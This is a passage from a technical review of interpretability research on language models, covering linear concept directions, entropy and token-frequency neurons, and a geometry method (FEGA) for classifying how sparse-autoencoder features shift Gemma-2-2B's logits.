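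The test covered 27 contrasts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, and four pairs of languages. For each contrast, the researchers averaged the differences over all word pairs but one, then measured how far the remaining pair's difference pointed along that average. They left that pair out of the average because it would otherwise align partly with itself. The left-out pairs were substantially more aligned with the average than 100,000 random word pairs for every contrast except the one between things and their parts, such as "bus" and "seats", possibly because the parts of different things have little in common.

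Countries and capitals passed the test. The pairs have in common the step from country names to capital names, and the shared direction raises "Vienna" relative to "Austria" and "Paris" relative to "France". This direction alone cannot look up a given country's capital, because if it also favours one capital over another, it favours the same one in every prompt.

Some contrasts had few word pairs, with 46 for English and French, 11 for male and female, and only 4 for pronouns and their possessives. The words also had to be single tokens, and some tokens have other uses. For example, the French word "est" is also the start of the English word "estuary". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that one pair can fit several concepts, and that concepts such as truthfulness have no specific word pairs. *A Survey on the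 Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that a known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues extended the approach to classes without an opposite, such as words for animals, in a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025).

The original study also steered LLaMA-2 by adding the male-to-female vector to its final vector on 15 prompts that the model would otherwise continue with "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. Across the prompts, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" hardly changed. Because the vector is added after the last layer, its effect on these log-odds has to be the same in every prompt. The experiment shows that the vector separates gender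 from capitalization, but it doesn't show that any component of the model pushes the output in that direction.

Most of the 27 contrasts were also nearly perpendicular to one another, except for related ones such as the verb forms. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such findings are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions, and reports the same geometry in random, untrained unembeddings after a similar rescaling. This is a good reason to give the perpendicularity little weight. The objection is weaker against the alignment within each contrast, because random differences in 4,096 dimensions are rarely aligned, and the comparison with random word pairs was a check for chance alignment.

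### Grammar shared across languages

The unembedding matrix can contain a direction that no feature uses. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, looked for single features that each represent a grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, in many languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, then trained a linear probe for each concept in each language, using text in up to 23 languages. For every probe they listed the 32 features with the most influence on its output.

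The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and one feature was on the gender list of all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama, ablating every feature on at least two languages' lists reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a small set of features.

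The probes read the same layer as the features, so these ablations don't show what the features do to the output. To test that, the researchers had the model translate sentences between English, French and German, plus Turkish for number and tense. During translation they set one feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation, then checked whether the grammar of the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing a single feature was often enough and rarely affected other grammatical concepts, but for some concepts it often failed. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some interventions produced degenerate text.

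A plural feature that favours "were" over "was" in English and "waren" over "war" in German could do so by pushing the output in one fixed direction, which would raise plural forms in every language and leave the rest of the prompt to determine the language. Alternatively, later layers could convert the feature into plural forms of the current language only, so its output direction would change with the language. Half the model comes after these features, so later layers have ample opportunity to do this. Brinkmann and colleagues classified the generated text and did not compare logit changes, so their results fit either account. Those results are strong evidence for a shared grammatical role but weaker evidence for a shared output direction. Hoang and colleagues compared logit changes directly in Gemma-2-2B and found a few features with a single direction.

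### Entropy neurons

A component can also change the whole output distribution, making the model more or less confident without favoring a class of words. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons of this kind in the last MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, just as an SAE feature adds its decoder direction. Only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix come after the last MLP.

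Earlier work on GPT-2 found last-layer neurons with unusually large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the differences between logits. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so a large vector that did nothing should have shrunk. These neurons are called entropy neurons because they affect entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

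Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions of the residual stream by how much the matrix scales them. In GPT-2 small, the scaling drops to nearly zero for about the last 12 of the 768 directions. They call these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

Such a write still makes the residual stream longer, and the final normalization divides by that length. If w has no direct effect on the logits, the new logits are approximately

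y′ ≈ [σ(h) / σ(h + w)] y

so they all shrink by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The top token has a probability of about 87%. If the write doubles the length of the stream, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top token's probability falls to about 67%. The ranking of the tokens has not changed.

To measure this, the researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and recorded how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the normalization scale held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger than the direct effect, in some cases many times larger. DLA also holds the scale fixed, so these neurons would look unimportant under it.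 The logit lens would still list top tokens for them, because some tokens always score highest, even when all the scores are tiny.

Rescaling explains about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture and training may be responsible.

Entropy neurons have a consistent role, but strictly speaking they do not have a fixed output direction. Subtracting the old logits from the new ones gives

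y′ − y ≈ −k y, where k = 1 − σ(h) / σ(h + w)

The neuron's effect points against the model's own logits, which differ from prompt to prompt. When the model is about to write "apple", the neuron lowers "apple" the most, and when the model is about to write "car", the neuron lowers "car" the most. The cosine between the neuron's effects in two prompts is about the same as the cosine between the model's logits in those prompts. Within one prompt, any two neurons that work purely in this way push along the same line. Because that line changes with the prompt, "reduces confidence" describes these neurons better than any list of tokens.

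### Entropy neurons during copying

Stolfo and colleagues also found that an entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence during copying. They gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens, so that induction heads could predict the second half. The activations of several entropy neurons changed during the repeat. Preventing one of them, neuron 11.2378, from rising above its average activation in the first half reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong.

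Next, the researchers forced individual induction heads to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches them off. Switching off head 5.1 made neuron 11.2378 much less active, while switching off head 5.5 or 6.9 alone made little difference. Switching off all three brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs a match of two or more tokens, so the neuron may respond mainly to longer repeats, though neither study tested this.

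The neuron is therefore regularly active during copying and affects the output, but it does not supply the copied word. A search for features that "support copying" could find both this neuron and a feature that promotes "board", even though their effects have almost nothing in common. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying in general.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing its last step. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each normalization with a version that divides by a constant, so that a residual stream with a larger norm no longer shrinks the logits. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the model without normalization. Ordinary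 fine-tuning also weakened these neurons' effect but did not eliminate it.

The altered model was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think that losing the entropy neurons only partly explains this, because the other layers now have to handle inputs of more varied length.

The same study shows that the normalization matters for ordinary components too. In GPT-2 small, the researchers compared each attention head's DLA for the correct token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the final normalization. The average gap was 49% of the average effect size, and it was zero without normalization.

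### Token-frequency neurons

Token-frequency neurons also change the model's confidence, but they do it through the logits directly. Common tokens such as "the" are a sensible guess when a model has little to go on. Stolfo and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the training data of Pythia 410M and defined a direction in logit space:

v(t) = log p(t) − average of log p over the vocabulary

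where p(t) is the frequency of token t. Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits raises common tokens relative to rare ones, and a negative multiple does the opposite.

The researchers looked for neurons that use this direction by ablating each last-layer neuron and then restoring the logits' original component along v. If this brought the loss most of the way back to normal, the neuron had been acting mainly along v. They found several such neurons in Pythia 410M, and others in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. Much of these neurons' effect lies along the same direction, up to sign, and that direction has a simple meaning. This is informative because a neuron's direct effect always has a fixed direction, but that direction need not be simple or shared with other neurons.

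Knowing a neuron's role may not be enough to predict the sign of its output direction. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, though one would expect the reverse. The researchers infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving toward the true frequencies means lowering the probabilities of common tokens.

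Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, later traced this effect to the unembedding matrix U. They used a least-squares fit, without running the model, to look for a residual-stream vector d such that softmax(U d) reproduces the token frequencies. They found a good match in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, the match was poor before training but became good within the first few thousand steps. On their account, a token-frequency neuron is one of many components that can write along d, and an attention head or an added steering vector could do the same.

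The direction d is fixed and the prompt sets only how much of it the model uses, as expected of a consistent feature. The amount is large at the start of a text and falls as the context becomes more informative. It stays high if the words are shuffled and rises sharply again where one article is spliced onto another. Reducing it by hand improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's scores on math word problems, while increasing it, or making changes of the same size in random directions, lowered them.

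### Answering in French and translating a word

Liu and colleagues use d to split the model's logits into two parts. If n is again the final normalized vector, and r is what remains of it after removing its component along d, then

U n = λ U d + U r

The first part favours common tokens in every prompt, with strength λ, and the second carries everything specific to the context. The split is exact, but the logit patterns produced by d and r are not necessarily perpendicular, even though d and r are perpendicular in the residual stream.

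The same kind of split separates two roles that are easy to confuse. "Answer in French" can have a shared direction, because raising French words relative to English ones helps whatever the answer is. "Give the French for this word" has to pick out one French word as well, and that word changes with the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and that translating "house" or "April" changes the logits as follows, in invented numbers:

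| Token | French over English | "House" over "April" | Translating "house" | Translating "April" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maison" | +3 | +1 | +4 | +2 |
| "avril" | +3 | −1 | +2 | +4 |
| "house" | −3 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| "April" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

The effect of translating "house" is the sum of the two middle columns, and the effect of translating "April" is the first minus the second. Both effects raise the correct French word by 6 relative to its English equivalent. Their cosine is 0.8 because most of the push is shared, as in the apple and car example. But "maison" gains 2 relative to "avril" when the word is "house" and loses 2 when it is "April", and this difference makes each effect a translation of the right word. If the shared and differing parts were the same size, the cosine would be 0, even though both effects would still favour French.

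The two parts need not come from the same feature. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a finding by Dumas and colleagues that models represent a concept such as "car" separately from the language and can transfer it between languages. If the rest of the model has raised both "house" and "maison", a feature that does nothing but favour French words is enough to put "maison" first. Kharlapenko and colleagues found separate features for translation and for the language, which suggests a similar division.

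A feature that supplies only the French part would have a cosine of 1 across the two prompts. If a feature also helps choose the word, its effect on "maison" relative to "avril" should change sign when the word to translate changes.

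## How Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis compares a feature's effects

Hoang and colleagues use Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to test a feature's consistency. They collect the feature's effects in up to 64 prompts into an "effect cloud" and test whether it has one direction, a few directions or no simple structure.

### Removing one feature from one prompt

The study uses SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through the model. For each prompt in which feature i is active, the researchers work at the position where the model predicts the answer:

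1. Encode the activation h to get the feature activations, and decode them to get the reconstruction ĥ.
2. Set zᵢ to zero and decode again, which gives ĥ − zᵢdᵢ.
3. Replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers and record the logits.
4. Replace h with ĥ − zᵢdᵢ and do the same.
5. Subtract the logits of step 3 from those of step 4.

If y(x) stands for the logits when the model continues from the vector x, the result is

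Δ = y(ĥ − zᵢdᵢ) − y(ĥ)

A negative entry means removing the feature lowered that token's logit, so the feature had been raising it. This sign convention is the opposite of the one in the earlier definition of total effect, but reversing the sign of every effect leaves the cosines between them unchanged.

Δ is a total effect, so it includes both the feature's direct effect and the later layers' response to the removal. The direct effect has a nearly fixed direction, so if it dominates, the cloud will have a single direction even if the later layers respond differently in each prompt.

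The intervention changes only one token position. Attention heads in later layers may attend to different words from that position, but the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same. The intervention would therefore capture little of the contribution of a feature that helps with copying by marking an earlier word. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, instead removed features at every position except the first.

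### Why the baseline is the reconstruction

Hoang and colleagues use the run with the SAE's reconstruction as the baseline for measuring a feature's effect. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing h with ĥ changes the logits even before anyone removes a feature. Suppose the logit of "apple" is 8.0 in the original run, 7.5 with the reconstruction and 7.1 after the feature's removal. Removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.4. Using the original run as the baseline would give a drop of 0.9, but 0.5 of that comes from the reconstruction error and would appear whichever feature the researchers removed.

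Adding the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, back to both runs also excludes its effect. The comparison is then between h and h − zᵢdᵢ. Guo and colleagues do this, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which computes the error once on the unaltered prompt and holds it fixed. With the error added back and every feature in place, the model gives exactly its original output.

Both designs remove the same vector, zᵢdᵢ, but from different starting activations. Because MLPs are nonlinear, a neuron can respond to the feature at one starting activation and not at the other. FEGA therefore measures a feature's effect when the model runs on an approximate activation. Hoang and colleagues restored the error in a separate test of whether their features matter for accuracy, so that test uses a slightly different intervention from the geometric analysis.

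Removing one feature at a time can also miss a role that several features share. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it, and suggests that other features may carry the same information. But in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed many combinations of the 16 most active features in each prompt and found that the sum of single-feature effects often predicted the combined effect well. The prediction was better for copying than for factual recall in all three of their main models. They measured a single score per prompt, so the effects on other logits might not add up as well.

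### From logit changes to cosines

Hoang and colleagues repeat the removal in up to 64 prompts where the feature is active. The effects vary in size, partly because the feature's activation varies, but a larger edit doesn't reliably produce a larger effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing another, which was a much smaller edit, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

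To compare directions alone, Hoang and colleagues divide each effect by its length. For prompts p and q,

v_p = Δ_p / ‖Δ_p‖

K_pq = v_p · v_q

The matrix K contains the cosine between every pair of effects. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because they compare each effect with itself. The main measure of consistency is the average of the other entries:

C = sum of K_pq over all p ≠ q, divided by n(n − 1)

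where n is the number of prompts. With 64 prompts, C averages 2,016 distinct pairs. If C is at least 0.80, the researchers say that the feature has a single direction, which they call a directed ray.

A feature's effects can vary somewhat and still meet this threshold. In the apple and car example, a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a shared push twice as long as the push toward each word. A copying feature that promoted a different word in each of 64 prompts could qualify as a directed ray if its effects also shared a large enough push. If all 64 effects lay on one line, C would still be 0.82 with three of them pointing the opposite way.

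A similar measure, applied inside the model instead of to its output, helps predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat with the activation differences used to build them. Vectors with higher cosine similarity to those differences steered the model more reliably.

Dividing by length gives weak effects the same weight as strong ones. In an example from Hoang and colleagues, the effects have lengths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. All four would count equally toward C, although the feature matters in only one prompt. FEGA flags such cases when the standard deviation of the lengths exceeds their mean, but the flag does not change the label.

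Weak effects may also have unreliable directions. The analysis discards an effect only if its length is 10⁻¹² or less, which is practically zero. When the researchers checked their calculations, they ran the model in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. If the main runs used the same format, rounding errors could determine the direction of the smallest effects and make a cloud look more scattered than it is.

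### The shortcut through the unembedding matrix

Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, but its residual stream has only 2,304 entries, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). Hoang and colleagues use this difference to avoid storing the full logit changes. Let δ be the change in the final residual-stream vector after normalization. Since Δ = U δ, the dot product of two effects is

Δ_p · Δ_q = (U δ_p) · (U δ_q) = δ_pᵀ G δ_q, where G = Uᵀ U

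The Gram matrix G has 2,304 rows and columns and needs computing only once. Each effect then takes up about 111 times less space, and the cosines are the same as those between the full logit changes. The researchers checked this on eight features with eight prompts each, and the cosines from the two calculations differed by less than 10⁻⁷.

The shortcut works only for the logits before Gemma 2's final step, a soft cap that keeps them between −30 and 30:

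capped logit = 30 tanh(logit / 30)

The cap shrinks changes to large logits the most. For example, raising a logit from 20 to 21 raises the capped logit by only about 0.65. In the same check, the capped and uncapped changes differed by as much as 1.44. FEGA therefore gives changes in the highest logits somewhat more weight than they have in the model's own probabilities.

Another problem with measuring angles between logit changes is that the angles can change while the probabilities stay the same. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that adding the same vector to every row of an unembedding matrix can change the cosine between two different rows to 1 or −1 without changing any probability. The proof is about the rows, but the same addition also changes the cosines between effects in FEGA, because adding a vector w to every row adds w ·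 δ to every entry of Δ. In Gemma 2, adding the same amount to every logit affects the probabilities only because of the cap.

The formula for G does not subtract the average row of U, so these shifts remain in the cosines. They would raise C if they had the same sign in every prompt and could lower it if their sign varied. A feature near the 0.80 threshold could therefore get a different label even if its effect on the probabilities were the same.

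### Two opposite directions

A low C can arise in several ways, so Hoang and colleagues apply four more tests in a fixed order and keep the first label that fits. They test for the more specific labels first. For example, a single direction also lies in a plane, but "single direction" is more informative.

Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis first checks for effects that lie along one line but point in opposite directions. A feature might promote "foo" over "bar" in half the prompts and "bar" over "foo" in the other half. With 64 such prompts, C would be −0.016, close to the value of 0 it would have if all the effects were perpendicular.

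The eigenvalues of K distinguish the two cases. Each normalized effect has length 1, so 64 of them have a total squared length of 64, which the researchers call energy. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next largest and so on, the share of energy in the best k dimensions is

S(k) = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all eigenvalues)

S(1) is 1 for the foo and bar feature, because all its effects lie on one line, and 1/64 for 64 perpendicular effects. A cloud counts as an axis if S(1) is at least 0.80, C is below the threshold for a single direction, and at least 15% of the effects point each way. With 64 prompts, at least ten effects must point each way.

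### A mixture of directions

The effects might also form a few separate groups, each with its own direction. To look for these, the researchers use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve for directions. Its density is highest at a central direction μ and falls off with the angle from it:

density at v ∝ exp(κ μ · v)

A larger κ means a tighter group. *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues, 2005) used mixtures of these distributions because Gaussian mixtures describe directional data poorly.

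Hoang and colleagues fit mixtures of one to four groups and choose the number of groups with a criterion that penalizes extra ones. They accept a mixture only if every group has at least 10% of the weight and an average internal cosine of at least 0.70. The weighted average of these internal cosines must also exceed C by at least 0.10. They also refit the mixture on eight subsets of the prompts and require the group assignments to stay similar.

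A feature with an accepted mixture may still have only one meaning, because the groups could correspond, for example, to different prompt templates or to different words being copied.

### A low-dimensional subspace

If the effects do not form a few tight groups, they might still be combinations of a few directions. The researchers test for subspaces of 2, 3, 4 and 8 dimensions and keep the smallest that passes. The best k dimensions must hold at least 90% of the energy, but this alone is not enough. For example, if the first dimension held 91% and the second 8%, two dimensions would hold 99%, but the effects would lie close to a line.

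They therefore also require the k-th dimension to hold a minimum share, and the next eigenvalue to be at most 60% of the k-th. Another requirement uses the participation rank, which estimates how many dimensions the cloud really uses:

participation rank = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where sₖ is the share of energy in the k-th dimension. If k dimensions share the energy equally, the rank is k.

| Dimensions, k | Minimum share in the best k | Minimum share in the k-th | Minimum participation rank |
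|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 90% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 90% | 3% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 90% | 1% | 5.0 |

### Low-dimensional variation around a mean

The last test checks whether a feature's effects vary around an average push in a few specific ways. A feature might always promote French words, for instance, but promote nouns more in some prompts and verbs more in others. The researchers subtract the average of the normalized effects. At least 10% of the energy must remain, and two, three or four dimensions must hold at least 80% of that remainder. Minimum participation ranks apply here too.

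The 10% requirement makes no difference in practice. The share of energy that remains is

(n − 1)(1 − C) / n

This test checks whether a cloud's remaining variation is low-dimensional. A cloud reaches the test only if C is below 0.80, so at least 17.5% of the variation remains even with eight prompts, the smallest number FEGA accepts.

### Clouds that fit none of these labels

Before any of these tests, Hoang and colleagues label a feature "insufficient effect evidence" and set it aside if fewer than eight usable effects remain, or if more than 30% of its effects are practically zero. The label is not a judgment about whether the feature's effects are consistent.

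Features that fail every test but come close to a simpler structure get a weaker, descriptive label. Suppose all 64 of a feature's effects lie on one line, but six point the opposite way from the rest. C would be 0.65, which is too low for a single direction, and six opposing effects are too few for an axis. If the feature also failed the later tests, its label would be "one-dimensional diffuse".

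"Unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse" applies when a cloud is not close to any of the simpler structures and there is positive evidence that its energy is spread over many dimensions. "Undefined geometry" applies when the researchers ran the tests but the results supported none of the main or descriptive labels, including "unresolved". An undefined cloud is therefore not evidence of diffuse effects. Under either label, the feature has failed the test for a single direction.

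A feature's effects can also form a diffuse cloud while sharing a substantial common push. Suppose a feature promotes a different word in each of 64 prompts, and the pushes toward these words are perpendicular. If it also has a shared push of the same length, C is 0.5. The best eight dimensions hold only 56% of the energy, and after subtracting the mean, the best four hold only 6% of what remains. None of the main labels fits, even though half of each effect's energy comes from the shared push.

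### One copying rule, several labels

The number of different target tokens among the prompts can also change the label. The table applies FEGA's published thresholds to an idealized copying feature, whose effects are practically identical when two prompts have the same target and perpendicular when their targets differ. These numbers are a calculation, not results from Hoang and colleagues' study.

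| Different targets | Prompts per target | Mean cosine, C | Energy in the best eight dimensions | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.00 | 100% | Single direction |
| 4 | 16 | 0.24 | 100% | Mixture of four directions |
| 5 | 12 | 0.19 | 100% | Low-dimensional variation around a mean |
| 7 | 9 | 0.13 | 100% | None |
| 8 | 8 | 0.11 | 100% | Eight-dimensional subspace |
| 16 | 4 | 0.05 | 50% | None |
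| 64 | 1 | 0.00 | 12.5% | None |

With 64 targets, each effect has its own dimension, so the best eight dimensions hold 8/64, or 12.5%, of the energy. This is below the required 90%, so no low-dimensional label applies.

With eight targets, each used eight times, every effect has a cosine of 1 with seven others and 0 with the other 56, so the mean cosine is 7/63, or 0.11. The effects form eight tight groups, but the mixture test allows at most four. At least one group would therefore have to combine different targets, and it would fail the requirement for internal similarity. All the energy is split equally among eight dimensions, and the effects qualify as an eight-dimensional subspace.

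The rows for five and seven targets are stranger. Seven targets fill only seven dimensions, and the eight-dimension test requires the eighth to hold at least 1% of the energy, so the cloud gets no main label. Five targets also fail the subspace test, but subtracting their mean leaves four dimensions, so the cloud passes the last test even though the feature has no push common to all its targets.

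The feature follows the same copying rule in every row, and only the prompts differ. Real effects would be less tidy, because pushes toward different words overlap and the same word can have different effects in different prompts. But the results would still depend on the number of targets.

FEGA's stability checks would catch this only in some cases. For a subspace, the researchers draw 20 random subsets of three quarters of the prompts each and check that the subspace hardly moves. In the example with eight targets, almost every subset of 48 prompts would still include all eight, so the result would look stable. The researchers can also leave out whole groups of prompts that share an entity or a template. If a group contained all the prompts for one target, removing it would leave only seven targets, and the eight-dimensional result would fail. FEGA would then mark the label as unstable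 but keep it.

A task with few possible answers will repeat targets more often within 64 prompts than one that copies arbitrary words, so its features are more likely to be labeled low-dimensional. A fair comparison between tasks would match the number of different targets, or at least report it alongside the labels.

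## What the analysis found for copying, rule-following, translation and facts

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to two groups of features in Gemma-2-2B, pointer-like and value-like. The pointer-like features were active in almost every prompt of a task such as copying. The value-like features came from a search for features that carry a city's country. Very few features in either group push the output in a single direction. Fewer than a third of the pointer-like features were labelled diffuse, although the researchers describe the effects of that group as predominantly diffuse.

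### Five tasks and three kinds of SAE

The tasks range from copying random words to recalling facts. The table shortens the prompts, most of which contain more demonstrations.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Random words including "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", then more words, ending in "attorney impair georgia all berry" | "enlarged" |
| Word Content | Demonstrations that link "produce" and "smell" to "find", then "agreed age miscellaneous reduced might meantime force smell produce" | "find" |
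| PrOntoQA | "Every storpist is a stopin", then "Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a" | "stopin" |
| Token Translation | English words with their German translations, such as "chair" and "Stuhl", then "apple" | "Apfel" |
| RAVEL city-country | "The city of Paris is located in the country of" | "France" |

The researchers classify copying, Word Content and PrOntoQA as pointer-like tasks because the prompt supplies the answer. Token Translation is a hybrid because the prompt sets the languages, but the model must have learned the German word in training. RAVEL's answers come from training alone.

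Every task except RAVEL had 50,000 prompts, made up of 1,000 families with 50 queries each. The prompts in a family shared a template, a set of demonstrations or a mapping. Every prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right.

PrOntoQA may involve less rule-following than its description suggests. In the example, "Every storpist is a" has already appeared, followed by "stopin", so an induction head could copy the answer without applying any rule. The model can't have recalled the answer from training, though, because the words are invented.

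The three SAEs each have 65,536 features and differ in how they keep most feature activations at zero. A ReLU SAE sets negative activations to zero and uses a training penalty to push more of them to zero. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies its limit across a batch of tokens and trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of features has to reconstruct the model's activation reasonably well without the others.

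### How the researchers chose the features

To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues looked at the last token before the answer. A feature had to be active in at least 90% of a task's examples. It also had to be active on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families. This excludes features for particular words, such as the "'board' is next" feature in GELU-2L. Between 4 and 78 features passed for each combination of task and SAE, for a total of 239, half of them from PrOntoQA.

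The 239 selections include repeats, because a feature that passes in two tasks counts twice. The overlap between two sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For Literal Sequence Copying and Word Content in the TopK SAE, it was 0.40, as four of the five copying features were also among the nine Word Content features. In the Matryoshka SAE, Word Content shared eight features with Token Translation and eight with PrOntoQA. The largest overlap in the ReLU SAE was 0.13. These overlaps mean that the 239 selections can include at most 207 different features.

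The researchers suggest that the shared features support computations common to many in-context tasks. The overlap in the TopK SAE may have a simpler explanation. Both tasks consist largely of lists of unrelated words, so a feature that responds to such lists would pass in both. This explanation fits the Matryoshka SAE less well, because its overlapping tasks look quite different.

The researchers identified the value-like features by intervening on the model's activations. Suppose one prompt asks for the country of Paris and another for the country of Tokyo. If a set of features encodes the country, copying their activations from the Tokyo prompt into the Paris prompt should make the model answer "Japan" without changing what it says about the language or continent of Paris. The researchers trained a mask, an on-off setting for every feature, to find a small set that does this.

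The mask kept 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE (about a fifth of the dictionary), 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. Of these 19,382 features, 8,750 had too few usable effects for FEGA, which left 10,632. The mask apparently kept many features that rarely do anything on these prompts, so the fact that it kept a feature is fairly weak evidence that the feature carries information about a country.

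No pointer-like feature appeared in the mask for the same SAE. This is unlikely to be chance, because 78 features drawn at random from the ReLU dictionary would include about 15 from the mask. But the selection methods alone could produce this separation. Copying a feature's activation between two prompts changes nothing if the activation is the same in both, so a feature that is always active at a similar level is unlikely to end up in the mask. The 90% rule favours such features. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't show that the model uses separate features for facts and operations.

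### Removing the pointer-like features together

A feature can be active throughout a task without contributing to it. To test whether the selected features contribute, Hoang and colleagues removed each set at the last position and measured accuracy on prompts that the intact model answered correctly. They repeated this with 20 control sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features activate. Each cell gives the number of features, the accuracy without them and, in brackets, the average accuracy without the controls.

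| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| PrOntoQA | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Token Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all twelve cases. One of the largest differences was on Word Content, where removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the controls reduced it to 93.6%.

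The matching can only be approximate because every feature that passed the 90% rule was already in the selected set, so the controls must be somewhat less consistently active. The researchers also tested each set only on its own task. If the model needs what these features carry for almost any prediction, removing them would also worsen its predictions on unrelated text.

Copying hardly depends on the five ReLU features, since the model was still right 95.7% of the time without them. Features for particular words may account for much of the copying in the ReLU SAE. Later attention heads could also still read the word from earlier positions.

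A large joint effect doesn't show that every feature in the set matters. One or two of the nine TopK features could cause most of the drop in Word Content, but the counts of FEGA labels weight every feature equally.

### How many features push one way

The table pools the three SAEs. "Low-dimensional" combines subspaces, low-dimensional variation around a mean and eight value-like features with the weaker label "one-dimensional diffuse".

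| FEGA label | Pointer-like selections | Value-like features |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| Low-dimensional | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Single direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Axis or mixture of directions | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Single directions are rare in both groups. This is the study's firmest result because it holds in all three SAEs and doesn't depend on how one interprets the undefined cases, which also failed the test for a single direction. But the labels don't show how far a feature fell short of the threshold, and one that just missed it would still have a substantial common push.

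Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse. This is true of 74 of the 80 selections with a defined label, but those 74 are only 31% of all selections. The 159 selections without a defined label had effect clouds that matched none of the patterns, including the diffuse one. Hoang and colleagues limit the claim to selections with a defined label in their detailed results and limitations, but not in the abstract. Diffuse is also the most common defined label among value-like features, at 55%.

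Low-dimensional structure is more common among the value-like features than among the pointer-like selections. It appears in 14% of the value-like features in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE, but in only one pointer-like selection in each SAE. This gap is too large and consistent to be a result of pooling.

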